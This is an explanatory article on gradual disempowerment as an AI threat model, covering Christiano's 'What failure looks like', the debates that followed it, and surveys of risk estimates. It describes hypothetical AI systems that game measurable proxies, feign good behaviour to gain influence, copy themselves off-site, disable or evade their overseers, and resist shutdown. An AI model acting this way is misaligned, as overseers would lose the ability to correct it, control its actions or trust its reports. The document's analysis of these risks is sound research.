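# Gradual disempowerment: from early sketches to a named AI threat model, and what it did to risk estimates

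## Sudden and gradual loss of control, and how risk estimates are stated

Gradual disempowerment is the permanent loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps, without any coordinated seizure of power. The name dates from January 2025. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers more often discuss, in which one or more AI systems seize decisive power over humanity. In both cases people end up unable to steer their own future. Anyone who comes to take the gradual route seriously has to decide whether to raise their estimate of the total risk from AI or whether that estimate already included it.

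### Two ways to lose control

The usual case for worrying about a sudden takeover rests on two ideas that Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, because a system will usually do better if nobody switches it off and if it has more resources. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people, without malice, because they might turn it off and because it can use the matter in their bodies. In less simplified versions, a system hides its aims from its developers until they can no longer stop it.

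*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a plausible sequence in which people lose control gradually and no such machine appears. A financial firm deploys AI trading systems that beat human traders, and politicians win elections with AI advisers. These early adopters gain, so their competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. Signs of harm come late. The systems have been pursuing measurable proxies for what people want, such as reported crime in place of actual crime, and the proxies turn out not to match what is good for people. By then people have lost much of their ability to correct the problem, because firms and governments that no longer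 depend on human work have less reason to respond to human wishes.

Each of these scenarios is a threat model, meaning a specific account of how AI could lead to catastrophe, with its causes and steps. For example, a threat model could begin with a system trained to make money that copies itself to outside servers and disables its overseers.

The two threat models differ in whether they require intent alignment to fail. An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, compared such a system to a human assistant who buys apples because he believes the boss likes them, when the boss prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned, because the definition concerns motives rather than knowledge or skill. Intent alignment has failed when an AI system seizes power against its operator's wishes, but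 gradual disempowerment requires no such failure. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the 2025 paper, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded that August, that humans could lose control even if every AI does exactly what people tell it to do.

That claim is consistent with Christiano's definition, which relates one system to one operator, and the operator may be a hedge fund or a ministry. Even if every hedge fund and ministry gets what it asked for, the public may not get what it wants. The main dispute is whether obedient AI would leave people without influence in practice, which many researchers doubt.

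### What a "probability of doom" measures

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count even if everyone survived it, but a plague that killed a billion people would not if civilisation recovered. Under this definition, the loss can be sudden or gradual. However, Kasirzadeh points out that the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines existential risk similarly, also took a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", which makes it unclear whether a slow loss counts. Other writers use narrower definitions. At the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he uses "x-risk", the common abbreviation of existential risk, to mean only extinction caused by AI.

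Researchers often summarize their whole view of AI risk as one figure, the "probability of doom" or p(doom). This figure is a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. The habit reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, publicly backed a colleague's resignation post and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios listed that figure alongside several older ones in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Klainerman (2026) cites two much higher figures in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project with lower estimates, in which AI forecasters put odds on disasters of a stated size.

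| Forecaster | Figure | Outcome | Date or condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | within ten years | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | human extinction | none given | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | human extinction | none given | Klainerman |
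| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | human extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |
| AI forecasters | under 5% | AI kills roughly a billion people | by 2050 | Harford |

Almost no two estimates in the table cover the same outcome, period and conditions. Hinton's range has no end date, so it could include an extinction two centuries away, which Hubinger's figure excludes. Amodei's 25% might cover many outcomes besides extinction. Williams's 70% assumes no regulation or slowdown. If Williams gave that condition a 50% chance, the unregulated scenario would contribute 35 percentage points to an overall estimate. Gradual disempowerment fits poorly in every row except Amodei's because it need not kill anyone, at least for a long time. A forecaster could put its probability at 90% and still report a low risk of mass death.

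The most cited survey of AI researchers uses a broader outcome. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording puts extinction and disempowerment into a single number, and nobody can separate them afterwards. Respondents saw one of three versions of the question:

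| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI seems to be only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the second probability should be no higher than the first, but its median is twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual may have contradicted themselves, but the same gap had appeared in the 2022 survey. Wording can have a much larger effect. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events.

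Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% band when the audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly altered version of the first question. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the new wording asked about "unimpeded" AI advances, so the tenfold difference from the researchers' 5% can't be read as disagreement alone.

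A p(doom) estimate also depends on whether "doom" includes disempowerment. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal exercise on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for the mildest scenario respondents would still call doom. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment. The dozen or so who gave probabilities, a tiny sample, had a median of 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life and another 15% for disempowerment without one. Someone who held both credences would report a p(doom) of 15% if they excluded disempowerment and 30% if they included it.

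### Partitions and the "other" box

A better way to state an estimate is to divide it across a partition, which is a set of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. For example, a football match ends in a home win, an away win or a draw, so the probabilities of those three results sum to 100%. When nobody can list every possibility, the partition needs a catch-all for everything not listed, like "some other candidate" in an election poll.

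In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the first of the survey questions above, in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, and had each pick the most likely primary cause from four options: rogue AI, an AI race, organisational failures and malicious use. There was no "other" option, so something like gradual disempowerment would have had to go under the AI race, which Kauk described as including pressure to "cede control to AIs" and growing dependence on them. About 10% of the answers were the AI race and 88% were rogue AI. Kauk warns that these outputs are not beliefs and probably echo published human opinion. But human respondents given the same four options would also have to put gradual disempowerment under the race, and readers could not tell how many of the race answers were about a slow handover and how many were about, say, automated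 warfare.

### Three responses to a newly named risk

A person who has never thought about gradual disempowerment as a separate danger might assign a 20% probability to an existential catastrophe from AI, made up of 15% for sudden takeover and 5% for a catch-all, "other AI catastrophes". The person then reads the argument for gradual disempowerment and finds it at least partly convincing. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the person's estimates could change.

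| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Other AI catastrophes | Total | No AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15% | not listed | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| Addition | 15% | 10% | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| Reallocation | 10% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| Already counted | 15% | 4% | 1% | 20% | 80% |

With addition, total credence in AI catastrophe rises. The extra ten points come from futures the person used to regard as safe, such as those in which developers solve intent alignment and everyone relaxes. With reallocation, the total stays the same, but credence moves from one catastrophe scenario to another. The person might decide, for instance, that some of the futures they had pictured ending in a machine coup would more plausibly end in a slow handover. In the last row, the person already had a vague sense that AI could go wrong in slower and messier ways, and had put 5% on it.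 They now have a name for most of that 5%, but their beliefs about what will happen haven't changed.

Which of these is reasonable depends largely on what the earlier 20% covered, and philosophers have proposed formal rules for such revisions. A published total that stays at 20% does not show which revision a person made. They may have reallocated or relabelled, or they may have added risk from gradual disempowerment while lowering their estimate for sudden takeover by the same amount over the same months. Telling these apart would require a breakdown from before the revision and another from after, and people seldom publish either.

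### Why the split matters for priorities

If the person in the table funds research, addition is a reason to spend more overall, because their estimate of the total risk has risen. Reallocation is a reason to move some money away from work on sudden takeover. If they had already counted the risk, the case for takeover work is unchanged, though a named problem is easier to fund than one grouped under "other".

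Nathan Barnard, in *Taboo P(doom)*, imagines two people with the same p(doom). One expects machines to strip humans for their atoms, while the other expects a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everyone may live very well. Barnard thinks these outcomes plausibly call for different interventions. To prevent a sudden takeover, researchers try to catch AI systems that deceive their developers, contain systems they do not trust, and build systems whose goals match those of their operators. This work could succeed completely without preventing gradual disempowerment, because the systems in that scenario were never deceptive. The measures that 80,000 Hours lists against gradual loss of control are mostly political and economic: tracking how much influence people and AI systems each have, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue progressively, and building AI delegates that represent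 ordinary people's interests.

Sudden and gradual loss of control are connected. Good intent alignment might help with both, since people could ask trustworthy AI systems how to keep their influence, and 80,000 Hours gives this as one reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is a pressing problem. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is much more pessimistic and expects gradual loss of control in worlds that would otherwise have survived the faster threats. If he is right, preventing a takeover reduces the overall risk less than it appears to, because some worlds that avoid a takeover will still lose control gradually. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment: Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*, as the paper was first called, one co-author said a large part of their interest in the subject was that gradual disempowerment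 makes a takeover more likely, much as races between developers do. A society that had already handed most of its work and decisions to AI systems would have few ways to resist a takeover.

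## 2019: Christiano's account of a slow failure

Before 2019, several writers had sketched slow ways humanity might lose its future. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) called one type of catastrophe "whimpers", in which civilisation survives and keeps developing but most of what people value gradually disappears. Moore (2016), in a popular guide to Bostrom's scheme, lists badly designed superintelligence under two other types, "bangs" and "shrieks". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) imagined a society of economic and technological marvels with no conscious being left to enjoy them, "a Disneyland with no children". The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), described how an economy might gradually stop serving people through a series of sensible business decisions. A battery company replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with algorithms and robots because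 each replacement raises profits. An automated fund then buys the company, and its batteries end up in trucks that supply other automated companies. In a simpler version, one firm turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two trade forever without a human customer. Alexander thought such a loop could arise only by accident, since companies start out serving people, and expected superintelligence to arrive before a whole economy of this kind could form. A reply that June, *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), objected that the robots could not multiply without permission if people owned the iron ore.

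Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like* on the forum LessWrong in March 2019. He wrote that none of its concerns were novel, but he tied them much more closely to how developers build AI systems. He rejected what he called the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, a sudden takeover by one malicious system. He expected AI to be widely used across the economy before anything went badly wrong, and described two ways it might then go wrong, "with a whimper" and "with a bang".

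### Part I: getting what can be measured

Part I distinguishes tasks whose results are easy to measure from tasks whose results are not. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would really bring about the society he wants is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded, so the helper has to understand the problem. Many other goals differ in the same way. Reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than how good a life is, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than effective control over resources.

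Machine learning widens the advantage that measurable goals have over vaguer ones, because developers adjust a system over a huge number of attempts until it scores well, and they need a measurable goal to score it against. Organisations with such goals therefore get more out of AI, and in Christiano's view they come to control a growing share of resources. At present, people thinking and talking about the future they want have a large effect on where society goes. Christiano expected that effect to shrink as automated reasoning, aimed at measurable targets, became more powerful than human reasoning.

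People would try to direct this power with proxies. Christiano gave four examples, concerning corporations, investors, legislation and law enforcement. He sketched the last in only two sentences, but it could run as follows. A city wants to be safe, but safety is hard to measure, so it has its police AI reduce complaints and raise the share of residents who report feeling secure. At first the system finds better patrol routes, and both the figures and actual safety improve. Once those gains run out, it becomes easier to improve the figures directly, and the system starts hiding its failures and making complaints harder to file. Officials notice, ban the tricks they have found, and add hospital records to the measures. This works for a few years.

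Then the system's methods become too complicated for any official to follow. The city buys a second AI to audit the first, but it has to judge the auditor by something measurable too, perhaps the number of violations it reports, so the same problem recurs. Eventually the police system manipulates and coerces residents, even as the survey results look excellent. A mayor who wants to switch it off must explain why the city should give up its best security figures ever, and other automated systems whose scores depend on the present arrangement work against the change.

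A milder version of this failure has already happened without AI. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) describes CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime and police activity. Its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. By Clarke's account, CompStat made cities much safer at first, but officers later under-reported crime and targeted people who matched the race and age of known offenders. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers told interviewers the true fall was about 40%. These figures are rough because Clarke took them from a podcast, but they fit the pattern of real gains followed by false ones.

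People eventually caught the tampering in CompStat. Clarke worried that tampering would be harder to catch in machine learning systems, which are difficult to interpret. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that such systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so a department that replaced its officers one for one might be no harder to inspect than before. Clarke's worry is stronger if a single system replaces the whole department.

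Christiano thought there might never be a moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong. Many would have a vague sense of it, and some would demand reform without knowing what to reform. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People really would get richer for a while, and the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. This makes Part I hard to test, because we would also expect rising incomes and contented survey respondents if AI were going well.

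Some early readers doubted that the story was about AI. In the comments, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether it described a future catastrophe or current events. Tobias Baumann, who works on risks of future suffering, pointed out that human organisations have always chased what is easy to measure. He asked why AI should make this worse, since a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano answered that most machine learning amounts to trying many things and doing more of what works. He agreed that the bias towards measurable goals was not inherent to AI, but thought it was the most likely thing to go wrong.

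### Part II: systems that seek influence

Part II begins with training, which searches through a vast number of policies, or rules for turning observations into actions, and keeps those that score well. Suppose one policy has a goal its developers never intended and understands the world well enough to plan. It has a reason to score well, since developers will deploy a system that does and give it responsibilities. It may therefore score as well as a policy with the intended goal, in which case training will not remove it. In a reply under the post some years later, Christiano gave the example of a policy that wants paperclips in the very long run and works out that a good score now will help it get them.

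Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Instrumental convergence was a reason to expect it often, since many different goals lead to seeking influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default.

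Influence-seeking behavior would also be hard to get rid of. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain influence. Overseers can recognize a pretense only while they understand more than the systems they oversee. Once people no longer do, they have to automate the oversight, and the automated overseers may seek influence as well.

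For a long time such systems would mostly be useful, earning money for their owners and giving sound advice, but occasionally one would fail badly. An automated company might take its investors' money and disappear, or the police system in the earlier example might start seizing resources to stop the city from shutting it down. Christiano saw no clear line between a system whose proxy has broken down completely and one that was never pursuing the proxy. People would learn to prevent the small failures, and if they did this well, they might have no medium-sized failures to warn them.

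The danger comes when society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, an event Christiano called a "correlated automation failure". Until then, an influence-seeking system gains most by cooperating, but past that point it may gain more from the aftermath of a disaster. The trigger would probably be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail under the unusual conditions, and their failures make conditions more unusual, which causes more systems to fail. Frightened people also make mistakes. When it is over, the surviving systems are too capable to remove. Christiano also allowed for a version with no visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order and nobody carries it out.

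During the slow decline in Part I, people hand over their institutions and lose the ability to check them, which prepares the way for this collapse. Christiano described the change from decline to collapse as "a rapid phase transition". A single future could therefore look like gradual disempowerment for twenty years and then like a sudden takeover in its last month.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned whether the systems would really turn on people together. He argued that those with the most influence would also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they might police one another. He wrote that the world's leaders could in principle all launch coups at once, but that this didn't make it likely. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without close coordination. Ngo thought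 coordination would be difficult among systems as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy among systems as powerful as countries. When he reread the post the following year, he found Part II too vague to distinguish a recoverable shock from an unrecoverable one, and became less confident in it.

### What the two parts assume about alignment

Christiano presented both parts as what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment". The failure is obvious in Part II, where the systems pursue goals their operators do not share, but easier to miss in Part I. Part I depends on developers being able to train AI to pursue a measurable target but not what the target stands for. An intent-aligned police AI would try to make the city safe, if its operators wanted that, and would tell them when the complaint figures had become misleading.

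Christiano did not expect this failure, and told commenters that in his median outcome, people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. The post describes the cases where they do not, so it does not cover the later argument that people could lose influence even to obedient AI. In a footnote, Clarke came close to that argument, worrying that Part I could happen even with a satisfactory solution to intent alignment, but left the possibility for another time. It could happen in the police example, where a chief whose career depends on the figures may want good figures more than a safe city, and an AI that faithfully served the chief would produce them.

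Wei Dai's first comment tested where this boundary lay. Dai thought AI risk had too many separate sources for one story, however broad, to cover most of the probability, and listed five more scenarios:

- AI-powered propaganda drives everyone effectively insane.
- Groups of people settle space with the help of their AIs, and each builds a utopia that is terrible or wasteful.
- Automated companies merge until one AI runs a country's whole economy, and it then turns on humanity.
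- AI systems fix human values in place too early, in a distorted form.
- The stereotyped sudden takeover happens after all.

Christiano replied that the economic merger and the sudden takeover would make the risks in his post worse without changing their outline. He classed the other three as different problems, unrelated to intent alignment as such. Dai found this division unclear, because mass manipulation looked like an extreme case of getting what we can measure, and the merger of companies looked like a problem that could arise without any failure of alignment. Dai also worried that readers would remember a vivid story about one risk as the main or only one. Researchers who later used "Christiano's scenario" as a category had to decide which of these cases it included, since Christiano and Dai had not settled the question in their exchange.

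### How long could the slow phase last?

The researcher Carl Shulman objected that the post misled readers about how the story ends. He pointed to a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, which took Part I to be about human irrelevance rather than extinction and described the systems in Part II as very good at influencing people. Shulman read the scenarios as ending with AI controlling armed forces that would by then consist of robots, and humanity dispossessed and unable to fight back.

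Christiano accepted much of this. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military, and he agreed that robot armies mattered in Part II. He did not think they were a short-term concern in Part I, because developers could probably train AI to avoid killing people, for example by rewarding actions predicted to lead to videos that viewers find acceptable. He thought the videos would still look fine once things had gone wrong, because the problem would lie in facts too complicated for viewers to understand.

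Shulman reminded Christiano of his earlier warning that a system trained this way might tamper with the cameras. Christiano answered that most routes to tampering would pass through stages that a weaker AI could spot and penalise, so this defence would fail only late. But he agreed that a robot takeover would follow soon afterwards in calendar time, perhaps within about a year, because he expected AI to speed up technological change enormously. He called Part I misleading in this respect. It describes the last period in which people could have changed the outcome, and that period might seem brief to an onlooker.

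Shulman doubted that the slow phase could last. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, much as they might reverse the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on social media. If they had already lost the power to do so, the decline would continue until they had almost no control. Either way, the world would end up at an extreme. The main exception he could imagine was a world where their own AI systems controlled the United States and China, while Japan's AI systems and robot army stayed loyal to people. Another commenter replied that partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to improve alignment.

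If Shulman is right, a world in which people still have some influence but are steadily losing it will eventually end in recovery or takeover. A forecaster who agrees with him should think slow decline is unlikely to be the final outcome, even if they think it likely to happen at some point.

### Why people might be unable to reverse it

In July 2020 Ben Pace, of the team that runs LessWrong, condensed the post to half its length and the comments to less than a tenth of theirs. He labelled Part I "failure by loss of control" and Part II "failure by enemy action". Some readers disliked the second label because people had built the systems by accident and the systems bore nobody any ill will. Part I describes an existential catastrophe only if the loss of influence is permanent, and Christiano had said little about why it would be.

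Clarke tried to fill that gap in September 2020, after about 70 hours of work, by proposing five mechanisms that could make the loss permanent. The first three mostly delay a response, and the last two could prevent one.

| Mechanism | How it would work with AI | Clarke's precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | An organisation that gives up AI falls behind those that keep it | Each Māori tribe in New Zealand needed British guns, though trading land for them weakened all the tribes |
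| Regulatory capture | People who profit from AI lobby against limits on it | Five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the EU from 2010 |
| Genuine ambiguity | The measured figures look good, so people disagree about whether there is a problem | Trade with the British at first made the Māori better off |
| Dependency and lost skills | Medical and law schools close, and nobody can replace the AI doctors and lawyers | Farming communities grew too large to go back to hunting and gathering |
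| Opposition | AI systems resist changes that would lower their scores | The British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war |

Shah thought dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect permanence, and found New Zealand an especially good analogy. New Zealand is a closer match for misaligned AI than for obedient AI, because the British were a rival group with its own aims. Clarke called the precedents "far from decisive", and in all of them the loss or damage lasted. The post suggests looking for cases in which the same mechanisms operated but people recovered, which would be a better test.

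Clarke also asked how bad the permanent state would be. People might slowly die out, as insects do in a world that others run. They might live without disease or ageing but spend their time in addictive virtual worlds, with no real freedom or understanding. They might be better off than today but have a say over only 1% of the resources humanity could eventually have used. Or the proxies might, after many corrections, capture much of what people value, which might not be an existential catastrophe. Clarke thought Christiano had the third outcome in mind but saw no clear reason why it would be the most likely.

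### Were the systems in Part I narrow?

Many readers took Part I to be about simple tools. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post from December 2019, summarised it as a story about "special-purpose AI" and said it was not likely enough to worry about. In January 2021, Ngo's post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* similarly discussed Part I among dangers from systems that have limited abilities and do not pursue goals of their own.

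Ngo objected strongly to this version of the argument. He argued that new technologies usually do more good than harm. Google's search engine, for example, has given people far better access to information even though it mostly optimises measurable things. People also tend to restrict technologies that hurt them, and a catastrophe on this scale should produce unprecedented support for doing so. He did not see where the pressure to hand over power would come from, since the largest technology companies have huge cash reserves and governments can punish them. He also asked how a narrow police AI could stop researchers from running surveys that revealed its failures. It would need to plan over long periods and overcome intelligent opposition, which would make it a misaligned general agent of the familiar kind.

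Christiano replied that he had not meant to draw that distinction. He said the systems in Part I could understand the world in detail and know exactly what they were doing. It was the developers who worked by trial and error, because they could not see inside the systems and had to choose among them by results. Ngo added a note to his post saying that he no longer fully endorsed the section.

They still disagreed about what goals such systems would learn. Ngo argued that reducing reported crime over ten minutes has almost nothing in common with reducing it over ten years, so developers could not train directly for the second. An AI that did well over years would have to rely on something more general that it had learned in training, most naturally a habit of following instructions. Christiano thought it might just as naturally learn to do whatever people would rate highly. Both habits earn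 good scores in training and look good for a long time after deployment, so developers could not easily tell which one they had produced.

Ngo also had an answer to this. Training needs so much feedback that each piece has to take little effort, but people can check a system much more thoroughly once it is in use. Whole academic disciplines might study the effects of the most powerful systems. A system that had never trained against these thorough checks would have had little practice at fooling them. Christiano expected the gap between the two kinds of feedback to be smaller, since developers would try to train for whatever the later checks measured. Neither had experiments that could settle this. Christiano put the chance of a good result, if developers really tried, somewhere between 25% and 75%, depending on whether he was arguing with pessimists or optimists.

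The exchange left Ngo more sympathetic to Part I but unconvinced that a "whimper" would be catastrophic. He asked why people couldn't keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems with better ones. Christiano's main answer was that change might become too fast to manage only five to ten years after serious investment began. He also thought the slow scenario might end abruptly, when people tried to replace the systems and failed.

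In a later comment quoted under the original post, Christiano described catastrophic versions of Part I as a subset, or a different framing, of "misaligned power-seeking", which he thought was the main way the damage would become permanent. On his view, then, an estimate of the risk from AI systems that seek power against people's wishes already includes the catastrophic risk from Part I.

### Structural risk

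Five weeks before Christiano's post, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described in *Thinking About Risks From AI* how AI could do great harm without any failure of alignment. They observed that analysts usually divided the risks into misuse, where someone uses AI for a bad purpose, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and on one person or system that should have acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation in which everyone acts. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

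Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced countries to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent but disputed account this helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI could similarly weaken nuclear deterrence. If it made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, a government that feared losing its weapons would have reason to strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war might involve no AI systems.

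Existing structures also affect how people build and use AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. The chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the project at the time. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

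Zwetsloot and Dafoe described the competitive pressure central to many accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which each decision-maker acts reasonably and changing any one of them makes little difference. Most of their examples concern war, privacy and markets, and they were not writing about a permanent loss of human influence. A later post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, equates one version of the idea with Andrew Critch's "robust agent-agnostic process", a social process that continues regardless of which agents carry out its parts. It also warns that a separate category of structural risks would have vague boundaries. The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, so a forecaster who added separate probabilities for accidents, misuse and structural risks would count crashes like it twice.

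## August 2020: researchers divide their credence among scenarios

By 2020, researchers had several competing accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but nobody had a good record of which ones their colleagues believed. Critics had attacked the original accounts by Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and most of the newer ones, including Christiano's, existed only as blog posts. That August, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance to divide their credence among these accounts, and 75 replied. They published the results the following June in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. The people they asked were independent researchers or worked at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy. Most had made this risk their career, so their views may differ a lot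 from those of AI researchers in general.

The survey asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and then to say how likely each scenario was to be the one that had occurred. Each answer is therefore a share of the respondent's estimate of the total risk. Someone who puts the total at 10% and gives a scenario a 20% share thinks it has a 2% chance of happening. If their total were 50%, the same share would mean a 10% chance.

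Respondents chose among five named scenarios and a catch-all:

| Option | What it covered |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what people value |
| Part 2 of *What failure looks like* | Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically, and people die out or permanently lose all influence |
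| Part 1 of *What failure looks like* | AI systems pursue easily measured goals in place of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence |
| War | People fight a war that AI has made worse, and their deliberate actions cause the catastrophe |
| Misuse | Someone intentionally uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind |
| Other scenarios | Anything else |

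The scenario named after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the standard sudden takeover. Clarke and colleagues later thought the name was a mistake, because the book describes many scenarios.

### What counted as Part 1

The description of Part 1 excluded any case in which the Superintelligence scenario or Part 2 also occurred, so its share covered only slow declines that never ended in either kind of takeover. A respondent who doubted, as Carl Shulman did, that the slow phase could last should have given Part 1 almost no probability. The exclusion stopped respondents from counting the same future twice, but it also makes the Part 1 figures a poor guide to how many researchers expected a slow decline at some stage.

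The word "some" creates another problem. Part 2 ends with people extinct or without any influence, while Part 1 requires only that they "permanently lose some influence over the future". Taken alone, that phrase could describe a loss too modest for most people to call a catastrophe. The question ruled out such losses by asking respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe had occurred, but anyone who forgot this while reading the description would have judged a much milder and more likely scenario.

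Part 1 also required AI systems to pursue the wrong goals. That excluded a future in which obedient AI systems gradually made people irrelevant, though such a future could still count as an existential catastrophe due to AI. The definition, given in the discussion under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* on LessWrong, covers any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. It explicitly includes cases where humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A respondent who feared gradual irrelevance under obedient AI in 2020 would have had to put it under "other scenarios".

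Clarke and colleagues admitted that the scenarios were not fully exclusive. Christiano, for example, had named war as a likely trigger for the collapse in Part 2. If a war between two countries made their automated systems fail together and the surviving systems then took control, one respondent might call that a war and another Part 2. The war option required deliberate human actions to be the proximate cause, but that doesn't settle how to classify a disaster that begins with human actions and ends with AI systems in control.

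How much this overlap matters depends on what the figures are used for. In 2023 the commenter Maxime Riché used them to estimate that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the figures could support such conclusions, because the respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and better cooperation could make both war and misaligned AI less likely. Riché replied that the overlaps seemed fairly small, especially between the three scenarios about misaligned AI and the two about war and misuse. That seems right for most futures, but Part 1 and Part 2 are harder to separate, because which one a future belongs to depends on whether a slow decline eventually ends in a collapse.

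### Similar averages from people who disagreed

The median share for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". The mean was 18% for Part 1 and 16% for both Part 2 and the Superintelligence scenario, a difference too small to mean much.

The six medians add up to between 70% and 83%, although the options were meant to cover every possibility. Medians need not sum to 100%, even when each person's answers do. Suppose three people each give 80% to a different one of three scenarios and 10% to each of the other two. Each scenario then has a median of 10% and a mean of 33.3%, so the medians sum to 30% and the means to 100%. The real answers were less extreme but had a similar pattern, with many low shares and a few very high ones.

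For the same reason, adding the medians of several scenarios does not reliably give the median of their combined share. Clarke and colleagues reported that the median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios about misaligned AI, though the three separate medians add up to 37.5% at most. In the invented example, the combined shares for the first two scenarios are 90%, 90% and 20%, so their median is 90%, but the two separate medians add up to 20%.

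Most researchers favoured some scenarios over others, even though the averages were similar. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a share of 70% or more. 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, which is weak evidence of strong opinions, since an even split among six options would give each only about 17%. But 64% gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, which is harder to do without favouring the others. Shah (2021), in the Alignment Newsletter issue *How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, also described the scenarios as roughly equal in aggregate even though individual researchers were opinionated.

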